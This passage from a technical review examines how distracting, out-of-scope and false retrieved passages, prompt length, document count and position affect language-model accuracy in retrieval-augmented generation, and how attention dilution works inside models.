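| gpt-oss-120b, MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MuSiQue | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |

Reasoning did not reliably protect against distractors. The same kind of distractor lowered Gemini's score by 51 points on MultihopRAG and by 1.6 on SealQA, a difference that a single average doesn't show. Across all 11 tests, which also covered mathematics, tool use and social bias, Lee and colleagues report that Gemini's average fell by 9.0% with random documents and by 38.3% with hard distractors. They used the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. With an ordinary average, the drop with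 hard distractors would be 29%.

Distractors that more closely resembled the question led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy, but longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models used the extra reasoning on text they had wrongly treated as evidence.

### True passages about the wrong thing, and false ones

In October 2026, Wang, Chu and colleagues (*MISLEADQA*) used the same questions to measure the effect of a misleading passage on its own and beside the gold passage. A developer needs both measurements to choose between joint and separate prompts.

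The dataset has 959 multiple-choice questions, each with three short passages. One question might ask for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. The gold passage gives the correct figure. The out-of-scope passage gives the 2016 figure and correctly labels it as such. The false passage gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015. Both misleading passages thus point to the same wrong answer. The five options are the right answer, this wrong answer, two other wrong answers and "Insufficient information".

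The questions include 400 about minimum wages in US states, 367 whose answers depend on a time or place, and 192 about different things that share a name. Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models (anyone can download their weights) with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They counted only the questions that each model had answered correctly without any passage, which left between 388 and 512 per model. The table shows how often the models then chose the misleading answer, averaged over the six.

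| Passages in the prompt | Out-of-scope passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| With the gold passage, average of both orders | 0.9% | 21.0% |
| With the gold passage first | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| With the misleading passage first | 1.4% | 38.1% |

The joint prompt almost eliminated the problem for out-of-scope passages. A model given only the 2016 wage often uses it even when the question is about the other year, but a model given the wages for both years can pick the right one. Out-of-scope passages are likely to be common when a system searches several sources, so this is strong evidence for keeping sources together if one of them has the right answer.

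False passages, by contrast, contradict the gold passage, and nothing in the prompt shows which of the two is right. Although the models had known the correct answer beforehand, they chose the false one 21.0% of the time and the "Insufficient information" option only 1.7% of the time. The order of the passages made a tenfold difference. Because the passages came after the question, the first passage was also the closest to it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being first from the effect of being close to the question.

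The figures are not enough to choose between joint prompts and voting. With voting, one of the separate prompts would also contain the gold passage, and the outcome would depend on how many of the other sources mislead the model.

The results also varied widely by model and type of passage. One model, OLMo-2-13B, chose the misleading answer for 72.8% of the out-of-scope passages. Without that model, the average falls from 29.3% to 20.6%. Passages about a different thing with the same name misled the models 73.6% of the time, compared with 7.6% for one set of questions about places. These groups came from different datasets, so differences in wording may explain some of the gap.

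For 200 questions, Wang and colleagues asked models directly whether each passage applied. The models correctly rejected only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages. They still chose the misleading answer for 20.3% of the passages they had rejected in this separate check, compared with 66.1% of those they had accepted.

### The cost of telling a model to trust only applicable text

Wang and colleagues told models to use only passages that apply to the question, and to abstain if there were none or if they conflicted. When the only passage was out of scope, this instruction cut misleading answers from 29.3% to 15.1%, mainly by raising the abstention rate from 12.2% to 77.9%. Correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models were also told not to rely on what they had learned in training.

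The instruction to abstain lowered accuracy even when the prompt included the gold passage, which contains the right evidence. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3% with the gold passage alone, and from 98.8% to 93.8% with the gold passage and an out-of-scope one. When the gold passage appeared with a false one, the models abstained 44.5% of the time, although they were instructed to abstain every time.

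The instruction probably suits separate prompts better than joint ones. If the model abstains on one source, a program can still count the votes from the others, but if the model abstains on a joint prompt, the program has no answer. The instruction gives little protection against a false passage in its own prompt, because the passage appears relevant. The models still gave the false answer 69.4% of the time.

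### When the model already knows the answer

The MisleadQA models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Wang and colleagues turned off the reasoning mode of the three Qwen models. Each passage was a single claim that named its year, place or subject. Real passages often leave such details implicit, which should make mismatches harder to spot.

Counting only questions that a model had answered correctly can make the measured rates of misled answers too high or too low. They can be too high because some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. On a subset of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues shuffled the options and kept only the questions that a model got right in all three orders, which removed more than a third of them. On the remaining questions, the model chose the misleading answer 17.6% of the time with an out-of-scope passage and 57.9% of the time with a false one,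 so models are misled somewhat less often when they know the answer securely. But the rates can also be too low, because people use RAG largely for questions that the model can't answer from memory, and it is likely to be misled more often on those.

Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, also found that added passages do less harm when a model already has the relevant knowledge, though they tested irrelevant passages. They added ten random documents to the ten each system had retrieved. Accuracy barely changed on ODEX, a programming test on which their Llama model scored 88% without retrieval. It fell markedly for most systems on LCA, another programming test, and on DialFact, a fact-checking test. Without retrieval, the model had scored 21% on LCA and 47% on DialFact.

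Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, and there is another explanation. Retrieval didn't help on ODEX, where a basic RAG system scored 86%, but on LCA the same system raised accuracy from 21% to 76%. A model that gains nothing from retrieved text loses little when that text gets worse. The added LCA documents may also have been harder to dismiss, since LCA's collection is a single code repository, whose files can look alike.

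A model's own knowledge seems to protect it well against text that offers no competing answer, but it protects much less well against text that does, as the 75.4% rate for false passages shows.

### Does unfamiliar text distract more?

A Wikipedia paragraph may resemble a model's training data more closely than a line from a medical vocabulary does. If unfamiliar text made models less accurate, or if models failed to use it whenever familiar text was present, that would be a reason to give specialized sources their own prompts. Xu and colleagues cited research on familiar and distracting input when they introduced KCMF, but there is little evidence for either effect.

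*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies how common patterns in training data override rarer ones, rather than how passages added to a prompt affect answers. When a model was asked for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men, because the training data mentioned male AI scientists far more often. Zhang and colleagues then trained models on data in which one kind of example outnumbered another. When Llama 2 had to give the date of an event, the error rate rose from 45.7% at a ratio of 10 to 1 to 70.5% at 100 to 1.

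In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, expressed the relationship as a formula:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

*P* is the number of common examples for each rare one, and α and *P_c* are constants fitted to the data. *R* is the rate at which the model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by the rate at which it answers the common question correctly. Formulas of the same form describe two other factors. Errors increased when the words that distinguish the rare case made up a smaller part of the sentence and when the model was larger.

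These experiments study patterns in the training data and conditions within a question, and none compares familiar with unfamiliar retrieved passages. The closest test is NQ-Swap, in which a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. A decoding method that gives more weight to overlooked words improved results on NQ-Swap by 18.3%. This suggests that models sometimes rely on what they learned instead of the passage, but it doesn't show that an unfamiliar passage makes them use the other passages less well.

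If overshadowing did affect the birth-column question, for instance by making the model overlook the word "month", separate prompts would probably not fix it, because each prompt would contain the same question.

Cuconasu and colleagues came closer to testing this directly by replacing the random Wikipedia passages with Reddit posts and then with strings of random words. Scores were no lower with either than with Wikipedia, and the best score with Reddit posts was 2.3 points higher. If unfamiliarity alone distracted models, the random words should have done the most harm, because they are about as unfamiliar as text can be. But this evidence is weak because the experiment used the restrictive prompt that Mazuryk and colleagues later found to distort the comparison.

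Relevance seems to matter more than familiarity. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), irrelevant sentences and random words slightly lowered the score most models gave the right answer, while a related sentence could help. Given the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favored "love" and "football". When the same prompt followed a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia, the model favored "Spanish".

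Models might also prefer text written by other models, which would matter if one source contained model-written summaries and another the original documents. The passages that Claude wrote for Amiraz and colleagues were, on average, less distracting than the best results of ordinary search, so model-written text doesn't automatically have an advantage. But the two sets of passages also differed in content. A proper test would compare human-written and model-written versions of the same claim and keep everything else the same.

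### From inserted text to real search results

Inserting a passage shows how it changes an answer, but the effect in practice also depends on how often a search returns such passages. Tests with random passages underestimate the harm, while tests with hard distractors can overestimate it because researchers choose passages that are likely to mislead. MisleadQA's rates apply only when a misleading passage is already in the prompt, so a developer would have to multiply them by how often the system's own searches return such passages.

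Many of these experiments also guarantee a gold passage, which real searches do not. When Cuconasu and colleagues ran ordinary searches, the top result contained the correct answer for only 25% to 30% of the questions, depending on the search method, and the top ten contained it for 61% to 67%. For the remaining 33% to 39%, ten results would have given the model no passage with the correct answer to weigh against a distractor, so the reassuring 0.9% from MisleadQA would not apply.

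Real sources may also repeat one another. An encyclopedia and a knowledge base, for example, may both give the same correct date or copy the same mistake. Most of these experiments instead pair one gold passage with passages chosen independently of it. Repetition could improve or worsen the answers from a joint prompt, and it matters even more for a vote, because two sources with the same error can outvote the one that is right.

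## Experiments that vary length, number of documents and position

When a search returns more passages, the prompt gets longer and contains more documents, more of those documents are plausible but wrong, and the passage with the answer may end up far from the question. Experiments that hold some of these features constant suggest that the plausible but wrong documents are the main reason answers get worse. Length, number of documents and position also matter, but mainly for small or older models, or in prompts much longer than a few sources would fill.

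### More documents in the same number of tokens

*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of documents in a prompt while keeping its length fixed. The experiments used two sets of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs from different articles, two to four of which hold the necessary facts. Each 2WikiMultiHopQA question comes with 10 paragraphs, two of which hold the facts. The remaining paragraphs are distractors on related topics.

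Levy and colleagues removed distractors step by step and filled the space by extending the remaining paragraphs with the surrounding text from the original articles. This kept the prompts at their original length (on average 2,400 tokens for MuSiQue and 1,845 for 2WikiMultiHopQA) and the evidence in roughly the same place.

Almost all the models did worse with more documents. The score was F1, which here measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one. Going from the fewest documents to the most lowered it by 5% to 10% on MuSiQue and by 10% to 20% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. These seem to be points of F1, judging by the detailed results for one model, Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters, on MuSiQue:

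| Tokens in the prompt | 2–4 documents | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 2,000–2,500 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 2,500–3,000 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Over 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The score fell by at most 0.02 up to the eighth document, and most of the loss came after that. A joint prompt with one or two passages from each of three sources would therefore lower the score only slightly.

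Qwen2.5 and its predecessor, Qwen2, were exceptions. Their scores hardly changed with the number of documents. Levy and colleagues think these models may be better at handling collections of documents. Their scores may also have had less room to fall. Given only the supporting paragraphs, the largest Qwen2.5 model scored 0.45 on MuSiQue, compared with 0.54 for Llama-3.3 and 0.52 for Gemma-2.

The experiment controls length well, but it doesn't fully separate the number of documents from their content. The distractors in these datasets resemble the question, while the text that replaced them came from the articles already in the prompt and wasn't chosen for that resemblance. Prompts with fewer documents therefore probably also contained fewer tempting wrong answers.

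A second version of the experiment used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors. As more were added, the large models improved on MuSiQue but got much worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA. If the number of documents were harmful in itself, scores should have fallen on both datasets. Levy and colleagues suggest that the supporting paragraphs in 2WikiMultiHopQA, which are only about two sentences long, leave the model more dependent on related text elsewhere in the prompt.

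The instructions, which restricted the model to the documents and allowed it to label a question unanswerable, may also have affected the scores. GPT-4o scored 0.20 on 2WikiMultiHopQA when given only the supporting paragraphs, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.65. Levy and colleagues mention overfitting as a possible reason, but it seems more likely that GPT-4o labeled answerable questions unanswerable.

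### Retrieving more and more passages

In a real system, retrieving more passages also raises the chance of finding the answer. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, measured the combined effect on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. They tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, increasing the number of passages from one to the limit of each model's context window.

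They compared two search methods. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and e5 compares vectors that represent meaning. The top 40 results from e5 contained the answer for 90% of the questions, compared with 73% for BM25.

With e5, accuracy rose at first and then either fell sharply or leveled off, while with BM25 it mostly kept rising or fell only slightly. The same happened on PopQA, another question set, where the top 40 results contained the answer 85% of the time with e5 and 57% with BM25.

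The size of the decline depended on the model and the number of passages. With 5 to 40 passages retrieved by e5, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on Natural Questions stayed between about 52% and 54.5%. Mistral-Nemo received up to 200 passages, and its accuracy ranged from about 42% to 56%.

With up to 40 passages, Gemma-2-9B's lowest score with e5 (about 47%) was above its highest with BM25 (about 42%), so the steeper fall with e5 is no reason to choose a worse search method.

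A good search method such as e5 finds most of the answers early, so later passages add mainly noise. BM25 is still finding new answers further down its list, and these can offset the harm from its wrong passages. The steeper fall with e5 therefore does not prove that its wrong passages are more misleading.

To rule this out, Jin and colleagues gave the model prompts of 5 to 40 shuffled passages, of which one was gold and the rest were wrong. The wrong passages came from e5, BM25, Contriever (another search method) or a random sample. Accuracy generally fell as the number of wrong passages grew, and passages from e5 lowered it more than the same number from BM25 or the random sample. Across all settings, accuracy ranged from roughly 45% to 75% for Gemma-2-9B and from 55% to 80% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini stayed accurate with random passages but not with those from the search methods.

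This is good evidence that plausible wrong passages do more harm than other wrong passages, and it agrees with the distracting effect that Amiraz and colleagues measured. But some of the "wrong" passages may have been right, because Jin and colleagues treated a passage as wrong if it didn't contain the exact wording of the expected answer. For the question of when the southwest wind blows across Nigeria, the expected answer is "Till September". In e5's top "wrong" passage, this wind reaches the south in February and the north in June. A model could reasonably answer "from February", but it would probably get no credit. A better search method finds more passages like this one, so the experiment could exaggerate the harm they do.

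Jin and colleagues also point out that accuracy was always below the share of questions for which the search had found the answer. Irrelevant passages, which they blame for this gap, can explain only part of it, because the models missed about a fifth to a quarter of the questions even in the easiest settings of the controlled test, where the gold passage was always present.

### Length without distraction

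In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened prompts without adding competing information. They split short problems into evidence and a question, put filler between them, and checked separately whether the model could still repeat the problem word for word. With about 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B could repeat 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Its accuracy on those problems still dropped by 24.2%.

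That filler consisted of essays, which might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. When they also moved the evidence next to the question and put the spaces before both, it fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral-7B.

The strictest test masked the filler so that the model could not use it. The only difference from the short prompt was then the distance between the evidence and the question. The table shows the starting accuracy and the change in points at two lengths. VarSum tests adding 3 variables from a list of 50, GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming.

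| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | 3,750 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B, no filler | 3,750 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 97.0 | −11.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −5.0 | −34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | −1.7 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | −11.3 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −4.7 | −11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | −5.5 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.3 | −7.9 |

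Length alone clearly harms these two small models' performance. At 3,750 tokens, or nearly 30 passages of 100 words, they lost 2 to 11 points. KCMF's three sources would have added only a few hundred tokens.

Scores fell less for larger commercial models when the filler was blank space. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on VarSum, 1 point on MMLU, 3 on HumanEval and 7 on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K and lost 4 or less on the other tasks. Du and colleagues report that a Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but that would leave it with 14.6% on a four-option test where guessing scores 25%, so it was probably refusing to answer or breaking the format. The Claude figures for VarSum and HumanEval are identical in every column, which is probably a copying error.

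Thousands of consecutive spaces are also unlike anything in ordinary documents, so the unusual input may cause part of the loss. Du and colleagues provide more practical evidence with a two-step method. The model first copies out the relevant text from the long prompt, then solves the problem in a new prompt that contains only this copy. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the long prompt, the method raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained less, rising from 68.4% to 72.4% on a question-answering test with 32,000 tokens of documents.

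Newer models show the same difference between weaker and stronger ones. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, used BABILong, a test that scatters simple facts about people and objects through the text of old books. He kept every fact and removed only book text, until a quarter of the prompt remained.

| Model | Score with the full text | Score with a quarter of the text |
|---|---|---|
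| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.325 | 0.429 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.725 | 0.733 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.933 | 0.950 |

The gains were statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus and GPT-5.5. Arjmandi says the latter two had already reached their ceiling. That is plausible for GPT-5.5, but Opus still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and removing the book text barely reduced its errors. For Haiku, removing half the text made no real difference (0.200), and only the largest cut helped. On GraphWalks, where the model has to follow connections in a long list, none of the four models improved significantly.

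Arjmandi also tried cutting out the middle of the prompt, regardless of what it contained. GPT-5.5's score on BABILong then fell from 0.921 to 0.308, because fewer than 1% of the cut prompts still contained all the facts. Separating text by source carries a similar risk when the answer depends on facts from more than one source.

### Lost in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) reported that models used a document less well when it was in the middle of a prompt than when it was near the beginning or end. GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 percentage points. The finding became one of the best-known arguments against putting many documents in one prompt.

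Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* and found a much smaller effect. They placed one gold document among 19 others and moved it through five positions, using 500 questions in each language. The table shows the accuracy gap, in points, between the best and worst positions.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
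|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500. Some gap would appear even for a model with no position bias, because the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of five scores. Most models still did slightly better with the gold document at the beginning or end, so the effect has not vanished entirely.

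These scores are for models that answer without reasoning at length first. When Li and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of two DeepSeek models, accuracy varied less with position. Of 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning, the version without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents in 25 and had missed the most relevant document in 18. Reasoning seems to help models find and reconcile the relevant documents in a crowded prompt, as well as reduce the effect of position.

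The other 19 documents were selected at random, however, so the test provides little evidence about a gold passage surrounded by plausible distractors. Jin and colleagues varied position with real search results. They put the highest-ranked passages at the two ends of the list and the lowest-ranked in the middle, so five passages would appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. This order made almost no difference with few passages but helped consistently with many.

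*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites 2025 research that found position matters only marginally in practical RAG, because positional bias affects distracting passages as well as useful ones. For example, if a model overlooks a gold passage in the middle of the prompt, it would also overlook a misleading one there.

Training and the type of task also matter. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that additional training on long texts made Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B much better at using information in the middle of its input. But in *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long documents, models were least accurate in the middle when they had to work with single words or whole paragraphs. When they had to supply a missing sentence, most did best in the middle, probably because they relied on superficial clues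 such as repeated words.

### A large test with ordinary search results

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence against a general problem with joint prompts in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. They tested 11 models on 1,500 questions, putting between 5 and 100 Wikipedia passages into a single prompt. The passages were ordinary search results from BM25 or a vector-based method. The researchers did not add distractors or ensure that any passage contained the answer. For most models, accuracy generally rose as the number of passages increased.

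Cao and colleagues also checked what happened to individual questions, since an average can rise while some answers get worse. Write *f(q, k, o)* for the score on question *q* with *k* passages in order *o*, and *f(q, 0)* for the score without retrieval. The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which retrieval did not make the answer worse:

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q,k,o} \mathbf{1}\left[f(q,k,o) \ge f(q,0)\right]$$

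*Z* is the number of cases in the sum. Retrieval size robustness is the share of cases in which the answer was at least as good as with every smaller number of passages:

$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q,i>1,o} \mathbf{1}\left[f(q,k_i,o) \ge f(q,k_j,o)\ \text{for all } j<i\right]$$

The last measure, retrieval order robustness, uses the standard deviation σ of the scores across three orders of the same passages:

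$$\mathrm{ROR} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q,k} \left(1 - 2\,\sigma_o[f(q,k,o)]\right)$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly without retrieval and with 5, 25, 50, 75 and 100 passages, but incorrectly with 10. Its no-degradation rate is 83%, because retrieval did no harm at five of the six sizes. Its size robustness is 80%, because one of the five prompts with more than 5 passages, the one with 10, did worse than a smaller prompt.

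All 11 models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues conclude that developers can usually add passages without worrying much about their exact number or order.

These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because a question that a model gets wrong every time counts as one where its answer never gets worse. This helps explain why some small models scored higher than larger ones, such as Llama-3.1-8B compared with the 70-billion-parameter version. Larger models know more answers from training, so they have more correct answers to lose. If a model can answer 60 of 100 questions from memory and has a no-degradation rate of 86%, it loses 14 of those 60 answers, or nearly a quarter.

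Retrieval made Mistral Large's answers worse at about this rate, in roughly 14% of cases, and lowered its score. Cao and colleagues estimate that the model would gain 12 points if it never lost an answer it could give without retrieval, and that o3-mini would gain about as much. No real system could achieve the full gain, because it would have to identify which of the two answers, with or without retrieval, was correct.

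The instructions may have made the models more robust. If the passages did not contain the answer, the models were to ignore them and use their own knowledge, so a failed search would do less harm. Levy and colleagues did not allow their models to use their own knowledge in this way.

Cao and colleagues also asked models to select the relevant passages before answering, but this didn't improve robustness. Showing the model the answer it had given without retrieval improved it, but sometimes limited how much the model could gain from the passages.

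These results are compatible with the decline that Jin and colleagues found. Their controlled test always included the gold passage, so further passages could only do harm. In ordinary search results, an extra passage may also supply the missing answer, and for most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested, this benefit outweighed the harm. Both experiments suggest that a joint prompt makes some answers worse.

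### Current models and very long prompts

In *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Leng, Portes and colleagues tested 20 models on RAG with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and longer where possible. Only a few of the newest models kept their accuracy beyond 64,000 tokens.

The limit has since risen considerably. MRCR, a demanding test, gives the model a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and asks it to reproduce one particular reply. For the version with eight such requests, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) lists a March 2026 score of 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and one million tokens. At one million, it lists 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's eight-request test between 512,000 and one million tokens, and 100% between 256,000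 and 512,000.

Progress has been uneven. CodingFleet, a website that compares models, scores Claude Opus 4.7 at 32.2% at one million tokens, less than half the score of Opus 4.6. Tasks that require more than finding and copying text also remain harder in very long prompts. On the version of GraphWalks where the model must identify the points within a certain number of steps, Claude Mythos 5's score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at one million, according to Agentpedia. The older Opus 4.8's score fell from 85.9 to 68.1.

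The remaining decline thus occurs at lengths hundreds of times greater than a typical joint prompt. A developer combining ten short passages from three sources has little reason to worry about length with a model of this class. However, neither MRCR nor GraphWalks includes a document that makes a false claim, so a near-perfect score doesn't show that the model can recognize a plausible but wrong passage. MRCR contains many similar replies, but the instructions specify exactly which one to return, and GraphWalks has a single correct answer that follows from the list.

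### Separating the four effects

The table compares the cleanest evidence for each feature and shows what would change if a program gave each source its own prompt instead of putting all the sources in one.

| Feature | Held constant | Effect | With per-source prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Evidence and question, with the filler masked | Losses of 2 to 11 points for two small models at 3,750 tokens | Each prompt is shorter |
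| Number of documents | Length and approximate place of the evidence | Losses of up to about 10 points on MuSiQue and 20 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but almost none for Qwen | Each prompt has fewer documents |
| Plausibility | Gold passage and number of passages | More harm from the wrong passages of a better search method, and least from random ones | A wrong passage no longer sits beside the gold passage but still affects its own vote |
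| Position | The documents themselves | Gaps of 2 to 3 points in English for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 | There is less of a middle to get lost in |

The evidence that the number of documents matters is the least conclusive, because Levy and colleagues changed the prompt's content along with the number. A better test would present the same text either as one document or as several. Until someone runs that test, the losses Levy and colleagues measured may be partly due to how plausible the content was.

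Length and position have clearer effects, but both are small for strong models in joint prompts of ordinary size. They are little reason to put sources in separate prompts unless the model is small or the retrieved text runs to many thousands of tokens. Even then, retrieving fewer passages or removing irrelevant text would shorten the prompt just as well, and the model could still combine facts from different sources.

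Plausibility is the feature most likely to matter with current models and the one that separate prompts address least. In the MisleadQA experiments, misleading passages did the most harm when they were alone in the prompt.

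## What irrelevant text does inside the model

A model has a fixed amount of attention to share out, which is a common explanation for why extra passages make answers worse. Each added passage can leave less attention for the useful one, but it doesn't have to. Researchers who looked inside models found that irrelevant text can also weaken an answer in ways that a shortage of attention doesn't explain.

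### How attention works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the running representation, and every layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's representation to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A token with a higher logit is more probable.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in many of these studies, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. At the final position, a head gives every position *t* in the prompt a score *s_t* for how well its content matches what the head has learned to look for. It then converts the scores into weights:

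$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights always sum to one. The head extracts some information *v_t* from each position, multiplies it by the weight, and writes the total into the running representation:

$$\text{write} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

### The dilution calculation

Suppose one useful token scores *s* points above *n* distractor tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is

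$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + n}$$

The table shows this weight for *s* = 5 and the value of *s* at which the token would receive half of the attention.

| Distractor tokens | Weight at *s* = 5 | *s* needed for a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.2 |

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove a more general version. They let the distractor scores vary at random, independently of one another, and show that the useful token's weight shrinks toward zero as the number of tokens *N* grows, unless its score grows too. To keep the weight at *p*, the score has to be about

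$$s = \ln N + \ln M + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

*M* is the average of *e^X* over the distractor scores *X*. Because *e^X* grows quickly with *X*, a few high-scoring distractors can raise *M* more than many low-scoring ones. This fits the finding that plausible wrong passages do the most harm.

However, the required score grows slowly. Tripling the number of tokens raises it by ln 3, or about 1.1 points, so a theorem about ever longer prompts is of little use for predicting what happens when three short sources are combined. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) derives the same logarithmic requirement for distractors that score almost as high as the useful token. It adds that writing out reasoning doesn't automatically help, because a reasoning token can't pass on more of the useful signal than its own attention captured.

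The proof by Mohsin and colleagues covers a single head with independent scores. A real model has many heads, and training can lead some of them to give useful text a very large advantage. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) lists ways the assumptions behind such results can fail. For example, the scores may become sharper as the prompt grows, or a fixed set of positions may keep a constant share of the attention.

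### Dilution in real models

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured these score advantages in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only in retrieval heads, the 1% to 2% of heads that respond most strongly to the gold passage. In these heads, the gold passage scored 7 to 10 points above repeated filler sentences but only 2 to 3 points above passages on related topics. The average difference between the two advantages was 5.83 points, so a token in a related passage drew about 340 times as much attention as a token of filler.

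If the same advantages held in short prompts, dilution there would be modest. With passages of equal length and an advantage of 2.5 points over distractors, the gold passage would get 86% of the attention that these heads give to passages when there are two distractors, 58% when there are nine, and 1% when there are 999. With an advantage of 8.5 points over filler, it would still get 83% when there are 999 filler passages. These figures are rough because they use average scores, while the highest-scoring tokens take most of the attention.

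Gao and colleagues also tried to make attention more selective by dividing all the scores by 0.9, which widens the gaps between them. Accuracy fell, and they think this is because the model had learned to work with the original scores. The test therefore doesn't rule out dilution as a cause of the errors.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observed dilution more directly. They trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) to name the relevant, or "gold", document in a collection placed in its prompt. They then measured how much of one layer's attention output came from the gold document. The last column shows how often at least one head in that layer gave the gold document the highest score.

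| Documents | Correct document named | Gold document's part of the output | At least one head ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 0.91 | 98% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 0.19 | 51% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 0.06 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 8% |

The layer's total output into the running representation shrank by only about a third between the first row and the last, but the content came from the wrong documents. When Gollapudi and colleagues let only the 256 highest-scoring documents through to the later layers, accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 18.8%, so competition among documents caused much of the failure.

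Dilution is only part of the explanation even here. In the simple calculation, the useful token always has the highest score but receives too little weight. With 5,000 documents, however, for two-thirds of the queries no head in this layer ranked the gold document first, so the heads were also scoring other documents above the relevant one.

The smallest collection already held about 45,000 tokens, and the gold document still supplied most of the layer's output. This model was trained for exactly that task, so an ordinary model might do worse, but the result shows that useful text can still contribute most of a layer's output in a long prompt.

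### Copying words from the prompt

Irrelevant text can also affect an answer because any token that appears in the prompt, even a random one, becomes more likely in the output. Niu and colleagues named this effect contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. The token typically starts with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and appearing in the prompt can multiply that by 10 to 100. False statements increase the effect more than true ones.

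To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads an on-off switch and trained the switches to widen the correct answer's lead over the copied word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this selected 36 heads. Without any added text, the distracting city ranked about 1,757th among the model's candidate tokens. Adding a sentence that mentioned the city raised it to about 38th, and turning off the 36 heads then lowered it to about 1,290th.

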